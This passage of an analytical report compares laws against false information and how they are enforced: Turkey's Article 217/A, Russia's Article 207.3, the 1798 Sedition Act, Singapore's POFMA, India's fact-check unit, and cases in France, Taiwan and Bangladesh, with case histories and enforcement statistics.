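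A case that ended on 12 November 2026 supports the dissenters. Two years earlier, the newspaper Sözcü published a report by Fırat Fıstık that the Defence Ministry had bought coolant for F-4 aircraft from Elbit Systems, an Israeli company. The ministry had announced the purchase on its own website, but it filed a criminal complaint on the day the report appeared. Bianet's *'Dezenformasyon' suçlamasıyla bir ceza da Fırat Fıstık’a* (2026) reports that the prosecutor argued the report was far from the truth and aimed to shape public perception. The court sentenced Fıstık to 15 months and deferred the sentence for five years.

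The website confirms the purchase but not Fıstık's claim that the ministry had turned down Turkish companies, which the court may have disbelieved. Even so, it is hard to see how a story about coolant could disturb public peace, or why anyone would write it purely to spread panic. Intent to shape perception is a much weaker test than intent to spread panic, and most journalism about a ministry would meet it.

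In August 2026, the local outlet Aydın Denge reported the death of a woman named Gülşen Erdoğan under the headline "Erdoğan passed away". Police detained four of its staff because the woman shared a surname with the president, according to CPJ's *Journalist İrem Delice arrested in Turkey on suspicion of ‘spreading disinformation’* (2026). A court released all four but jailed Delice, who had written the story, after the prosecution appealed.

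The headline could have been clickbait. Investigators could check this against how the outlet usually announces local deaths. Its publisher says the story was routine. But even an editor who wanted readers to think briefly of the president would have been seeking clicks, and the law requires an intent purely to create anxiety, fear or panic.

Correcting a mistake doesn't reliably protect a journalist, although it is some evidence that they were not trying to deceive anyone. Mehmet Yetim, who edits a local broadcaster, corrected an error in a report about an incident at a school. A court still jailed him before trial in April 2026, according to CPJ's *Journalist Mehmet Yetim arrested in Turkey for ‘spreading disinformation’* (2026).

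These cases often never reach the question of intent. Kerem Altıparmak, a legal scholar, was present when a judge questioned İsmail Arı, a reporter whom police had arrested in March 2026 over four pieces of content. One of them alleged irregularities worth 630 million lira involving a public foundation. Arı pointed out that after his story appeared, a state directorate filed its own complaint and prosecutors prepared two indictments over the matter. Altıparmak told Söylemez that prosecutors in these cases often don't identify which part of a report is false. Until they do, nobody can properly assess whether the falsehood was likely to disturb the peace or whether the reporter meant it to.

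### How often Turkey uses the article, and against whom

The Justice Ministry doesn't publish statistics on Article 217/A, so the totals come from figures that a ruling-party politician gave to a parliamentary committee. According to MLSA's *Freedom of Expression in the Shadow of Censorship Law* (2025), the authorities investigated 4,590 people in the first two years. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey launches thousands of investigations under ‘disinformation law’* gives 4,590 as the number of investigations, but its yearly figures add up to only 4,188, so 4,590 is probably the number of people.

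The data journalism outlet Veriler Ne Diyor found that the authorities had accused 83 journalists under the article by spring 2026, as Bianet reported. It counted 54 investigations, 39 court cases, 11 detentions and 10 arrests. Press-freedom groups often mistakenly give the total, 114, as the number of times prosecutors charged these journalists. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s disinformation law used to charge at least 83 journalists since 2022* reports that 41 of the 54 investigations ended without further action.

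| What the source counted | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 4,590 | October 2022 to October 2024 | MLSA |
| People jailed | 33 | October 2022 to October 2024 | Stockholm Center for Freedom |
| Journalists accused | At least 83 | October 2022 to spring 2026 | Bianet |
| Court cases against journalists | 39 | October 2022 to spring 2026 | Bianet |
| People acquitted in monitored cases | 20 | To March 2026 | MLSA |
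| People with deferred sentences in monitored cases | 8 | To March 2026 | MLSA |

The last two rows count the individuals in MLSA's list of cases. Eleven of the 20 people acquitted were the president and board members of the Istanbul Bar Association, who stood trial together. A deferred sentence stays off a person's criminal record if they commit no new offence for five years, which gives a journalist a strong reason to be careful during that time. Two of the eight deferred sentences rested mainly on a different charge, incitement to hatred.

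The share of cases that involve journalists depends heavily on which cases are counted. MLSA reports that over 72% of the cases it monitors target journalists and other media workers, but it defends journalists and follows their trials. By February 2025 it had identified 65 journalists under investigation, between 1% and 2% of the 4,590 people in the official total. The true share is probably higher, because MLSA can't find every case, but most of the people investigated were apparently not journalists. Outsiders don't know who they were, or how many had only complained about the government on Facebook.

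In MLSA's count of investigations of journalists, the largest groups concern the February 2023 earthquakes (15), corruption (11) and elections (7). The earthquake reports that MLSA describes were mostly about official negligence and slow aid, rather than the kind of claim that could send rescuers to the wrong place if false.

The conditions in Article 217/A have probably helped some defendants. Turkey's highest appeals court overturned the conviction of Sinan Aygül, the first journalist jailed under the article, and the lower court then acquitted him in 2024. But MLSA's own list of cases includes Yüsra Batıhan, a journalist who received a deferred ten-month sentence for earthquake reporting, which contradicts its claim that every concluded case against a journalist ended in acquittal. Courts convicted three more journalists, Murat Ağırel, Barış Pehlivan and Zafer Arapkirli, on 14 April 2026,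 according to IPI's *Turkey* (2026), a joint statement by press-freedom groups. Given these convictions and Fıstık's sentence in November, journalists can rely less on an acquittal than they could two years ago.

### Russia's Article 207.3

Russia added Article 207.3 to its Criminal Code in March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The article punishes anyone who publicly spreads "knowingly false information" about the use of the armed forces while presenting it as reliable. It describes that use as defending the interests of Russia and its citizens and maintaining international peace and security, so the government's justification for the war is part of the definition of the crime.

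The basic offence carries up to five years in prison. The sentence rises to between five and ten years if, for example, the speaker acted out of political hatred, and to between ten and fifteen if the statement had grave consequences. Harm therefore affects the sentence, but prosecutors don't need to show any to get a conviction. The law protects the army's standing. The requirement that speakers knew the information was false should protect them.

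This requirement did little to protect Mikhail Bezrukikh, a 76-year-old from Primorsk, near St Petersburg. After a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Odesa on 2 March 2024, he commented in a local social media group that the death toll had risen to nine, including a three-month-old child and the child's mother. Numerous eyewitness videos confirmed the strike, and the final toll was 12, according to *Fear Statistics. Part 2* (2026), an analysis of court records by the Russian news outlet NeMoscow. The court held that his comment was false because it did not match the Defence Ministry's official information. In December 2025 it sentenced him to two months of correctional labour, with 5% of his pay going to the state.

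The court compared Bezrukikh's comment with the ministry's account, not with what had happened in Odesa. This test also makes it easy to prove that a speaker knew a statement was false, because the ministry publishes its account and a court can assume that anyone who contradicts it knew what it was. Truth is no defence, because evidence of the strike can only show that Bezrukikh disagreed with the ministry.

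Courts reasoned similarly in other cases. A court in Kyzyl found that a woman's comment about Russian soldiers raping and killing civilians misrepresented the purpose of the army's actions. A Ukrainian journalist was sentenced in absentia to eight years for an interview about destruction and civilian deaths that also contradicted Russia's Defence Ministry. His lawyer pointed out that a Ukrainian would naturally rely on statements from Ukraine's Defence Ministry.

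Russian courts had heard 337 cases under the article by 1 January 2026, and NeMoscow found that they sentenced the defendants in 293 of them. They ordered compulsory medical treatment, usually in a psychiatric hospital, in another 22. Most of the remaining cases went back to prosecutors, moved to other courts or ran out of time. NeMoscow's breakdown includes no acquittals. NeMoscow could read only 120 of the verdicts. Of these, 70 imposed prison terms, many on people who had already left the country. The longest sentence was 11 years in absentia, for the lawyer and blogger Mark Feigin.

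It is less clear whether use of the article is declining. The Russian rights group OVD-Info recorded 45 new cases in 2025, down from 79 in 2024, but it also knew of 106 court decisions that year (*Repression in Russia in 2025*, 2026). Courts may have been working through older cases. Official figures can't settle this because the Supreme Court's Judicial Department has not published its statistics for 2025 (Current Time, *Число осужденных за "терроризм" в России за год удвоилось*, 2026).

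The charges also don't always depend on a factual claim. In April 2025, a court convicted a warrant officer, Seferbeg Gadzhiev, under this article for what The New Times' *In Russia, a soldier was accused of military 'fakes' for 'defeatist talks'* (2025) describes as defeatist talk. Someone who expects his side to lose can hardly know that this expectation is false.

### The Sedition Act of 1798

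The American Sedition Act gives reason to doubt that better drafting will prevent abuse, because it was a reform by the standards of its time. Under the English law of seditious libel, truth was no defence, and until 1792 judges generally decided whether the words were criminal. The American act covered only "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the president. The writer also had to intend to defame them, bring them into contempt or disrepute, or stir up hatred or unrest. Defendants could defend themselves by proving that their writing was true, and juries could decide the law as well as the facts. The act expired on 3 March 1801.

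Congress passed the Sedition Act of 1798 during an undeclared naval war with France. President John Adams and his Federalist party controlled the government, and prosecutors used the act mainly against editors and politicians from Thomas Jefferson's opposition Republicans. Historians long counted about 14 prosecutions. Wendell Bird went back to the court records for *Criminal Dissent* (2020) and found roughly twice as many.

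The requirement of malice did not protect the defendant in the first trial. Matthew Lyon, a Republican congressman from Vermont, had accused Adams in a published letter of a thirst for "ridiculous pomp". At his trial in October 1798, Justice William Paterson told the jurors to consider whether anyone could use such language without intending to bring the president and the government into disrepute. The letter itself was thus enough to prove intent. Lyon received four months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and voters re-elected him while he was serving his sentence.

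Truth was not much use to Lyon as a defence, since nobody can prove that pomp is ridiculous. He still tried to use it, asking Paterson, who had dined with Adams, whether he had noticed any pomp. Paterson replied that he had seen only plainness and simplicity.

Defendants who had made factual claims had to prove them. Prosecutors tried Thomas Cooper, a lawyer and writer, in 1800 over a handbill that criticized Adams's decisions in office. Although the act covered only false writing, Justice Samuel Chase told the jury that Cooper had to prove every claim he had made, so a defendant who proved two of three claims would still lose. Chase also refused to let Cooper call Adams as a witness. A few weeks later, at the trial of the journalist James Callender, Chase excluded a defence witness because his testimony could not prove the whole of one of Callender's claims.

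The juries were not independent enough to make up for this. Federal marshals appointed by the president summoned the jurors. At Callender's trial, one juror said he had already made up his mind about the book, and Chase seated him anyway. Chase also stopped Callender's lawyers from arguing to the jury that the act was unconstitutional, although the act itself gave jurors the right to determine the law.

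The Sedition Act lapsed on schedule, and Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under it. But its expiry date, 3 March 1801, was the last full day of Adams's term, so the act covered the entire election campaign of 1800 and ended before a Republican president could use it against Federalists. It also protected the president but not the vice president, who was Jefferson.

The prosecutions jailed several opposition editors while voters were deciding whether to keep Adams. They did not silence the opposition as a whole, since the Federalists lost that election.

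### When the criticism is the proof of intent

Courts have to infer intent from evidence. In a fraud trial, that might be an email in which the seller admits that his pills are chalk. The email is separate from the advertisement, and an honest seller would not have written it. In Lyon's case, the jury had to infer his intent from the letter alone. People who attack a president in print usually do want to discredit him, whether or not their criticism is accurate. If prosecutors can prove intent from the criticism itself, an intent requirement protects almost no one they would want to charge.

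Considering motive can even work against the speaker. In Russia, a motive of political hatred makes the sentence longer, so a court that treats harsh words about the war as evidence of hatred will punish the fiercest critics most.

An intent requirement is more useful if it concerns what speakers believed rather than how they felt about the government. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled that public officials suing over criticism of their official conduct must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court called this "actual malice", but hating the official is not enough to meet the test. Later that year it applied the rule to criminal libel. Under this rule, Lyon's dislike of Adams would have been irrelevant, and prosecutors would have needed evidence that he didn't believe his factual claims.

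Even a well-drafted intent requirement mostly helps people who reach a courtroom with a fair judge. In February 2024, Nigeria narrowed its cybercrime law, which had covered false messages that merely caused annoyance. The law now requires that someone "knowingly or intentionally" spread a falsehood in order to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life. That May, armed police seized Daniel Ojukwu, a reporter who had written about alleged corruption in the president's office. They held him incommunicado and did not tell him what he was accused of until the fourth day, according to CJR's *How Anti-Cybercrime Laws Are Being Weaponized to Repress Journalism* (2025).

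The amendment may still help defendants at trial. A Nigerian digital rights lawyer told CJR that prosecutors usually can't prove the elements of the offence. But police don't have to prove them to make an arrest. Nigerian journalists also face accusations more often under other parts of the cybercrime law, such as cyberstalking, than under the false-news clause, and a better definition of intent in that clause doesn't affect those cases.

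## Who decides what is false

Someone has to decide whether a particular post meets the definition of a falsehood, and that first decision is often final. A court may be able to overturn it later, but only if the speaker can afford to go to court.

According to a preliminary review by Abbas and colleagues, laws that let an official body rule on whether a statement is true usually give the first decision to a minister or an administrative agency, and courts hear appeals. In some civil-law countries, a court decides first. A decision by a minister or agency, known as an executive determination, takes effect before any judge has agreed with it.

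| First decider | Example | Who starts the case | What can happen before a judge rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Singapore's 2019 act | The minister | The speaker has to publish a correction |
| Government fact-checking unit | India's 2023 rule, which a court struck down | The unit | A platform risks its legal immunity if it leaves the post up |
| Independent regulator | Latvia's electronic media council | The regulator | The regulator can restrict a service |
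| Court | France's 2018 election law | A prosecutor, candidate, party or anyone else with an interest | Nothing |
| Court | Taiwan's Social Order Maintenance Act | The police | Police can question the speaker |

### Approval before an order and review after it

Suppose that six days before an election, a blogger writes that the health ministry has closed a third of the country's hospital beds, and the ministry says it has closed a tenth.

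If the ministry needs a judge's approval, its lawyers have to bring the bed figures to court, and the post stays as it is until the judge agrees with them. If the ministry can act first, the blogger has to publish a correction that day, then find a lawyer and bring a case himself. If he can't afford to, the ministry's finding stands, even if he was right about the beds. Even if he wins three weeks later, people will have already voted.

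When a judge has to approve the order first, delay hurts the public, because a false claim can spread while the judge reads the file. When a judge only reviews the order afterwards, delay hurts the speaker, because a true claim can carry an official notice calling it false until the case ends. A few hours' delay could lead to deaths if a post sends people towards a burst dam, but it rarely matters much if the post is about a ministry's budget.

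A judge who approves orders in advance asks whether the government has proved its claim. When judges review orders afterwards, they may assume that officials acted lawfully and ask the speaker for reasons to doubt it, as judges do in Singapore.

### How a minister orders a correction in Singapore

Singapore's parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) in May 2019, and it came into force that October. The country's digital ministry told parliament that a minister can order a correction only if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister believes a correction is in the public interest (MDDI, 2024).

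Both conditions are broad. The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019*, in the official text on Singapore Statutes Online, treats a statement as false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", on its own or in context. The statement need only be visible to one internet user in Singapore, and the speaker's beliefs don't matter. The public interest includes, among other things, security, public health, elections, relations with other countries, peace between different groups and confidence in public bodies. A minister can act after the author has changed or withdrawn the statement, according to the copy of section 10 on LawPlayer, a legal reference site.

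The POFMA Office, which issues the orders, has to follow the minister's instructions, so it does not provide a second opinion. When an author refuses to comply, the measures usually escalate as follows:

1. **Correction direction:** The author has to attach a notice saying that the statement is false, usually with a link to the government's account.
2. **Targeted correction direction:** If the author hasn't complied, typically within a day, the platform has to show the notice to everyone who saw the post.
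3. **Access blocking order:** If the statement is on a separate website, internet providers may have to block the site.
4. **Declaration:** A minister can make a site or page a "declared online location" if it has carried at least three different falsehoods within six months, all of them the subject of directions. Its owner has to warn visitors and can't earn money from it.
5. **Access disabling order:** If the owner ignores those duties, a platform has to block the page for users in Singapore.

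Ministers can also order an author to stop communicating a falsehood, or order a platform to hide it. For serious falsehoods, a general correction direction requires platforms, newspapers or broadcasters to show a correction to all their users.

In October 2024 the Minister for Home Affairs directed Kokila Annamalai, who campaigns against the death penalty, to correct several posts. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction* (2024), she had falsely claimed that the government schedules executions arbitrarily and that the state does not bear the burden of proving a drug trafficking charge. She did not comply. Six days later the minister ordered Meta and X to alert users who had seen the posts, and the ministry referred her for investigation.

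Her claim about the burden of proof was partly an argument about how to describe the law. Singapore presumes that a person caught with more than a set amount of a drug intended to traffic it, and the accused must prove otherwise. A lawyer could call her claim wrong, but the minister who ruled on it was also responsible for the policy she was attacking.

### The enforcement record

POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 92 cases, some of which produced several orders.

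| Measure | Number to 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Correction directions | 146 |
| Targeted correction directions | 39 |
| General correction directions | 5 |
| Stop communication directions | 0 |
| Disabling directions, to hide a particular falsehood | 0 |
| Account restriction directions | 0 |
| Access blocking orders | 5 |
| Access disabling orders | 3 |
| Declared online locations | 27, of which 16 have expired |

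No minister has used the act to make an author stop communicating a falsehood or to make a platform hide a particular one, which supports the government's claim that it mainly corrects speech instead of removing it. But eight orders have blocked whole websites or pages, including any accurate material on them. Officials have since cancelled one of these orders and lifted another.

The official totals include little detail about who received the orders. The best source on recipients is Goh's (2024) count for the Straits Times newspaper in *Five years of Pofma*, which covers 163 orders up to June 2024, including declarations.

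| What Goh counted | Main results |
|---|---|
| Topic | COVID-19 (44), Ridout Road (11), a supposed plan for a population of 10 million (10) |
| Ministry | Communications and Information (24), Health (23), Home Affairs (22) |
| Recipient | Alex Tan and pages he managed (27), The Online Citizen and its successor (21), Kenneth Jeyaretnam (12) |
| Delay between post and order | 6.25 days on average, most commonly one day, and 40 days at the longest, leaving out some outliers |

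The Ministry of Communications and Information, now MDDI, comes first partly because its minister issues the declarations and blocking orders for the other ministers. Two cabinet ministers rented large state-owned bungalows on Ridout Road, and an official investigation cleared them of wrongdoing in 2023. One of them, K. Shanmugam, had issued 28 orders by mid-2024, more than any other minister.

Alex Tan, The Online Citizen and Jeyaretnam together received about 60 of the 163 orders. Tan ran the States Times Review, a site hostile to the government. The Online Citizen is an independent news outlet, and Jeyaretnam leads an opposition party.

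Comparing Goh's count with the official one suggests that enforcement has changed. Ministers issued about 33 correction directions between June 2024 and July 2026, a slower rate than before, but the number of targeted directions roughly doubled, from 20 to 39. A targeted direction usually follows a refusal, so more recipients may now be refusing to comply. Or ministers may now be involving several platforms in each dispute; the totals don't show which.

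### What a recipient has to prove

A recipient who disagrees with a direction first asks the minister to change or cancel it. If the minister refuses, the recipient can appeal to the High Court, and the direction normally stays in force in the meantime. When the government introduced the act, it said a judge could hear a case about nine days after the recipient's request to the minister.

The Court of Appeal first considered these rules in 2021, in appeals by the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, and The Online Citizen. Two High Court judges had disagreed about who must prove whether a statement is false. The Singapore Courts case brief *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* explains how the Court of Appeal settled this.

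The recipient must first show a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion, meaning enough evidence to make doubt about the direction reasonable. The minister then has to answer it, and the court decides which account is more likely. The judges reasoned that the law presumes officials act lawfully, and that without this requirement people could bring baseless challenges and leave the minister to prove everything. The minister must still give grounds for calling a statement false, so recipients know what they have to answer.

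This burden is heaviest when only the state has the evidence. The Online Citizen had reported a Malaysian rights group's allegation about hangings at Changi Prison, including a claim about what officers were told to do if the rope broke. The court upheld the direction, noting that the outlet had offered no evidence that the allegation was true. It made no difference that the outlet had only reported someone else's allegation. An outside journalist could hardly have obtained such evidence without a witness from inside the prison.

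The court's approach to meaning also favours the minister. The judges held that a direction can stand if an appreciable segment of the audience in Singapore would reasonably read the material as making the false claim, even if the author meant something else. The Democratic Party had written about a "rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals and managers losing their jobs. The minister objected to this as a claim that the number was rising, and the court agreed that enough readers would understand it that way.

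The party won on another point. A graphic showed falling employment among "local" professionals, which the minister took to include permanent residents as well as citizens. The judges thought readers would understand it to mean only citizens, because the post complained about the displacement of "home-grown" talent. They set aside that part of one direction in 2021, after Singapore's general election of July 2020.

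In these appeals, judges examine whether the statement is one of fact, whether it is false, and whether anyone communicated it in Singapore. They leave the question of public interest to the minister. A recipient can therefore win by showing that the statement is true, but not by showing that the mistake was too small to matter.

The Court of Appeal also upheld the act under Singapore's constitution. It accepted that a statement keeps its constitutional protection until a court finds it false. But it held that a correction direction doesn't restrict free speech, because authors can keep their text online and say they dispute the direction. The judges added that even if a direction did restrict speech, parliament was entitled to treat lost trust in the government as a threat to public order.

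### The case for and against letting ministers decide

The government's main argument for letting ministers decide what is false is speed. In April 2020, it responded the same day to a Facebook page that accused it of covering up COVID-19 case numbers. A court probably could not have routinely responded that quickly during an epidemic.

Many directions take much longer to issue. In 2021, a blog post about vaccines had been online for 40 days before a minister acted. On 9 March 2026, The Online Citizen published an article about the appointment of the Attorney-General, and the Law Minister had a correction direction issued on 23 March, according to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026). A ministry that takes two weeks to prepare its response would usually have time to ask a judge first.

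The government also points out that corrections leave the original text online, so readers can compare both versions. Eugene Tan, a law professor quoted by Goh, likens this to a legal right of reply. However, a newspaper that prints a minister's reply does not have to say that its own article was false. The Online Citizen similarly argued in court that a direction compels authors to defame themselves.

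A correction can also be expensive or politically damaging. The March 2026 direction required The Online Citizen to publish a notice in the Straits Times as well as on its own pages. MDDI (2026) defended this by saying that falsehoods spread offline and that the outlet had a history of publishing them, with 25 correction directions in six years. In February 2024, the opposition politician Leong Mun Wai stepped down as his party's secretary-general to take responsibility for a direction he had received.

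The third argument is that the act excludes opinion, criticism, satire and parody. This exclusion protects someone who calls a policy cruel or stupid. It gives less protection to someone who supports that opinion with figures, because the act also covers statements that are only partly misleading. The Democratic Party's sentence about job losses, for example, was part of an argument for changing the government's policy on foreign workers.

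Critics' main objection is that ministers rule on claims about their own work. The Minister for Home Affairs ruled on Annamalai's claims about executions, and in the Ridout Road case, the government ruled on claims about two of its own ministers. During election campaigns, senior civil servants take over the power, and they issued 20 correction directions during the 2020 campaign. The handover keeps candidates from signing orders against their opponents, but the civil servants work for ministers who are seeking re-election.

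Critics also say that the government uses the act mainly against its opponents. Carol Soon, a researcher who gave evidence to parliament before the act passed, told Goh that although false statements are common online, directions generally go to prominent political figures and activists. She thought this reflected their influence. Opposition politicians may say they are targeted for their views, and it is impossible to tell from the list of recipients alone which explanation is right.

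Abbas and colleagues conclude that the available evidence can't show whether the concentration on a few recipients reflects selective enforcement, repeated non-compliance or both. Enforcement records usually lack the comparison with government supporters needed to settle this.

The totals also omit informal pressure. In October 2021, the Ministry of Home Affairs wrote to eight people and a Facebook page about posts that it said misrepresented Shanmugam's words in parliament. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts. Only the activist Jolovan Wham did not, and he received the direction. The official record therefore includes the action against Wham but omits the other eight cases.

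The record also doesn't show how the law affected other speakers. The government promised not to target academics, and Alton Chua, a professor of communication, told Goh it was hard to tell whether officials had spared academics or academics had censored themselves. It is also unclear whether readers trust the corrections. In a survey about the 2020 election, 39% of about 2,000 people were confident that regulations like POFMA had reduced false information online, 20% disagreed and the rest were neutral. These answers don't show whether reading a correction changed anyone's mind.

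### India's fact-check unit

Judges in India rejected a similar arrangement. In April 2023, the central government amended its internet rules to let its own fact-check unit identify "fake or false or misleading" information about any of the government's business. Platforms would have had to make reasonable efforts to keep that information off their services or risk losing safe harbour, their legal immunity for what users post.

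Under this system, the government could have gotten posts removed without ordering anyone to delete them. If a comedian posted a sketch about a railway minister's punctuality figures and the unit flagged it as misleading, the platform would probably delete it, because the sketch would earn it almost nothing and keeping it up could lead to lawsuits or prosecution. The comedian, who cares far more about the sketch than the platform does, would have no part in the decision.

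The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and a magazine association challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, but no platform joined them. The Supreme Court of India's *Editors Guild of India Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024) records that the government cited this in the rule's favour, while a lawyer for the challengers said that platforms had no commercial reason to fight when they could simply take posts down.

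In January 2024, the two judges hearing the case disagreed. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck the rule down completely. Justice Neela Gokhale upheld it, but only with these limits:

- A platform would only have to add a disclaimer to a flagged post.
- The rule would apply only to people who knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- It would cover only speech that India's constitution allows the state to restrict.
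- Any blocking would have to follow the existing legal procedure.

These limits would have made the rule much milder, but they came from what the government's lawyer had told the court, and none of them was in the rule's text. Another lawyer for the challengers argued that a promise to apply an unconstitutional law fairly can't save it. A later government could also abandon the promise without changing the rule.

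On 20 March 2024, with a general election approaching, the government named its Press Information Bureau as the fact-check unit. The bureau's usual job is to publicise the government's work. The Supreme Court suspended the appointment the next day.

A third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, broke the tie in September 2024 by siding with Patel, and the Bombay High Court formally struck down the rule in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024). According to the legal news site Bar and Bench, he found that the unit would be "the arbiter in its own cause", because the government would be judging claims about itself. He also found that the rule didn't define fake, false or misleading, so lawful posts were at risk and platforms would remove too much. The rule also applied to a claim on a website but not to the same claim in a printed newspaper.

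Chandurkar also rejected the government's argument that people could go to court afterwards. He held that later review was not an adequate safeguard when whoever made the first decision had an interest in the outcome. He said the court could not uphold the rule by ignoring the word "misleading", since that would mean deleting part of the text instead of interpreting it.

Singapore's judges accepted some of the features that he rejected, but the two systems differ. Singapore's act gives the speaker formal notice and an appeal, and the text usually stays online. India's rule would have put the pressure on platforms and given the speaker no such appeal. Singapore's constitutional test allows limits on speech that parliament considers "necessary or expedient", while Indian courts decide for themselves whether a restriction is reasonable.

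The Indian government appealed in December 2024. On 10 March 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to have three judges hear the case but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*. The Chief Justice said online misinformation could be dangerous and that any regulation would need clearly defined safeguards. When the challengers asked who decides what is fake, the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake", The Wire reported.

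The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the government asked the court to hear it together with challenges to the government's online takedown portal (The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*). In the meantime, the fact-check unit has no power under the rule.

### Independent regulators

An independent regulator could avoid the conflict of interest that troubled Chandurkar. Ministers usually can't overrule its decisions or dismiss its members for decisions they dislike. A regulator can also develop expertise, and it can act faster than most courts.

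But a regulator's independence from the government doesn't necessarily protect dissidents. Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council, which is formally independent of ministers, can restrict services that threaten national security or public order, and Abbas and colleagues note its particular focus on Russian propaganda. In December 2022, it revoked the licence of TV Rain on security grounds. TV Rain, a Russian station critical of the Russian government, had gone into exile after the Kremlin blocked it over its coverage of the war in Ukraine. A presenter had said on air that he hoped the station had helped Russian soldiers with equipment. The station said he had misspoken and dismissed him.

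### Courts that decide first

Courts are usually more independent still, but their procedures vary. Brazil's electoral court can act against false information about elections under a 2019 resolution. In October 2022, between the two rounds of a presidential election, the court allowed its president to extend a removal order to identical posts elsewhere without a new request. This helped the court keep up with copies, but it also let a judge initiate further removals, which made the roles of accuser and decider less separate.

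A French law of December 2018 separates those who can challenge a claim from the judge who rules on it. In the three months before a national election, a prosecutor, candidate, party or anyone else with an interest can ask a judge to stop a false claim from spreading online. The judge has 48 hours to decide, and can act only if the claim is likely to distort the vote and is being spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, such as paid promotion or bots.

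The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld this procedure but narrowed it. Both the falsehood and the risk to the vote must be obvious, and the judge must be able to establish objectively that the claim is false. Opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations are exempt. The Singapore Democratic Party's sentence about job losses would have been much safer under this test.

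The first case under the law, in May 2019, was over a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner. After protesters entered the grounds of the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris on 1 May, he tweeted that they had attacked the hospital and assaulted its staff. Two Communist politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove the tweet before the European elections.

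The court refused on 17 May. It found that Castaner had exaggerated a real event, since protesters had entered the hospital grounds. There was no evidence that anyone had spread the tweet artificially, and others had quickly disputed it in public, so voters could hear both sides.

Only ministers can start Singapore's correction procedure, so an opposition politician can't use it against a minister. The French procedure was also open to the government's critics, although they lost their case. Its strict conditions limit abuse, but they also make the law weak against an influential person who posts a harmful lie without bots or advertising. The 48-hour limit didn't guarantee a quick result either, because it starts only when someone files a case. The ruling on Castaner came 16 days after his tweet.

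In Taiwan, judges also decide before the state can impose a penalty, but the police investigate and choose which cases to refer to a summary division of the district court. The Social Order Maintenance Act, which contains the ban on rumours, allows up to three days' detention or a fine of up to NT$30,000, roughly US$1,000. Judges appear to have imposed no penalty in most of the cases referred in 2019 and 2020, often because a post, even if wrong, was unlikely to disturb public order.

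Those dismissals suggest that the judges were a check on the police, but they also mean that police were investigating many people who the courts thought did not deserve a penalty. In July 2019, without needing a judge's approval, police questioned Su Hung-dah, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, over a video he had posted months earlier criticising the government's plans for the National Palace Museum.

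## Criminal penalties, arrest before trial, and who may complain

Taiwanese police questioned Su Hung-dah without a judge's approval but did not jail him. Under Bangladesh's Digital Security Act of 2018, police could arrest a journalist at home without a warrant, take his phone and leave the case open for years. Courts convicted hardly any of the journalists accused under the act, yet many of those who later spoke to researchers said they had begun to censor themselves.

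### How a case can punish without a verdict

Whether police can hold a suspect depends largely on how the law classes the offence. In Bangladesh, police may arrest someone without a warrant if the offence is "cognizable". The suspect has a right to bail if the offence is "bailable", but a judge can refuse bail if it is non-bailable. In *The Ordeal*, Riaz (2024) counted 14 non-bailable offences among the act's 20.

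False information and defamation were bailable offences, but police often added charges that were not bailable. Khanna and Epps (2025) examined 222 cases against journalists in a study for the Clooney Foundation for Justice, which gives free legal aid in free-speech cases, and the Centre for Governance Studies (CGS), a think tank in Dhaka. Where they knew the charges, 95% of the accusations involved more than one offence. One journalist posted allegations that money had been diverted from a construction project. Police added a non-bailable charge of using identity information without permission because he had posted photos of the politicians he was writing about, and he spent 12 days in jail.

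Getting bail can take far longer than that. In May 2020, police charged the journalist Ikhtiyar Uddin Azad over a Facebook post about food shortages during the pandemic. The charges included cyberterrorism, an offence meant for attacks on computer systems. He spent eight months in jail and went through 17 hearings before the High Court granted him bail. The case took almost three years to collapse and cost him nearly 600,000 taka, roughly US$6,000.

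Police arrested the writer Mushtaq Ahmed in May 2020 for criticizing the government's response to COVID-19. Courts refused him bail six times, and he died in prison after ten months. A government inquiry attributed his death to natural causes, while his former lawyer suspected that torture had damaged his health.

Police also took phones or other devices from at least 15 of the 30 journalists whose cases Khanna and Epps examined closely. Several said they then couldn't call their families or a lawyer. A reporter's phone contains the names of people who talked to him in confidence, so taking it can frighten them too.

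The act gave police 60 days to investigate, plus short extensions. In July 2024, ten months after the act's repeal, 125 of the 222 cases were still at the investigation stage. Police had made arrests in over half of the accusations at that stage. While a case is open, police can return at any time to journalists, who can't clear their names until there is a trial.

Of the 30 journalists, 20 said they censored themselves afterwards, and three left the profession. Mamunur Rashid Nomani, one of the 30, still works as a journalist but no longer reports on the city corporation whose mayor he had allegedly photographed. These 30 cases were probably harsher than most. Police arrested 27 of the 30, whereas in the wider set journalists went to jail before trial in 55% of the accusations with a known outcome.

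### Who was accused in Bangladesh, and how the cases ended

CGS began collecting cases in early 2020, using news reports and other sources. Riaz's analysis covers the whole period the act was in force, from October 2018 to September 2023, and includes 1,436 cases, 4,520 accused people and 1,549 arrests. The law minister told parliament that there had been 7,001 cases by the end of January 2023, so CGS found only about a fifth of them.

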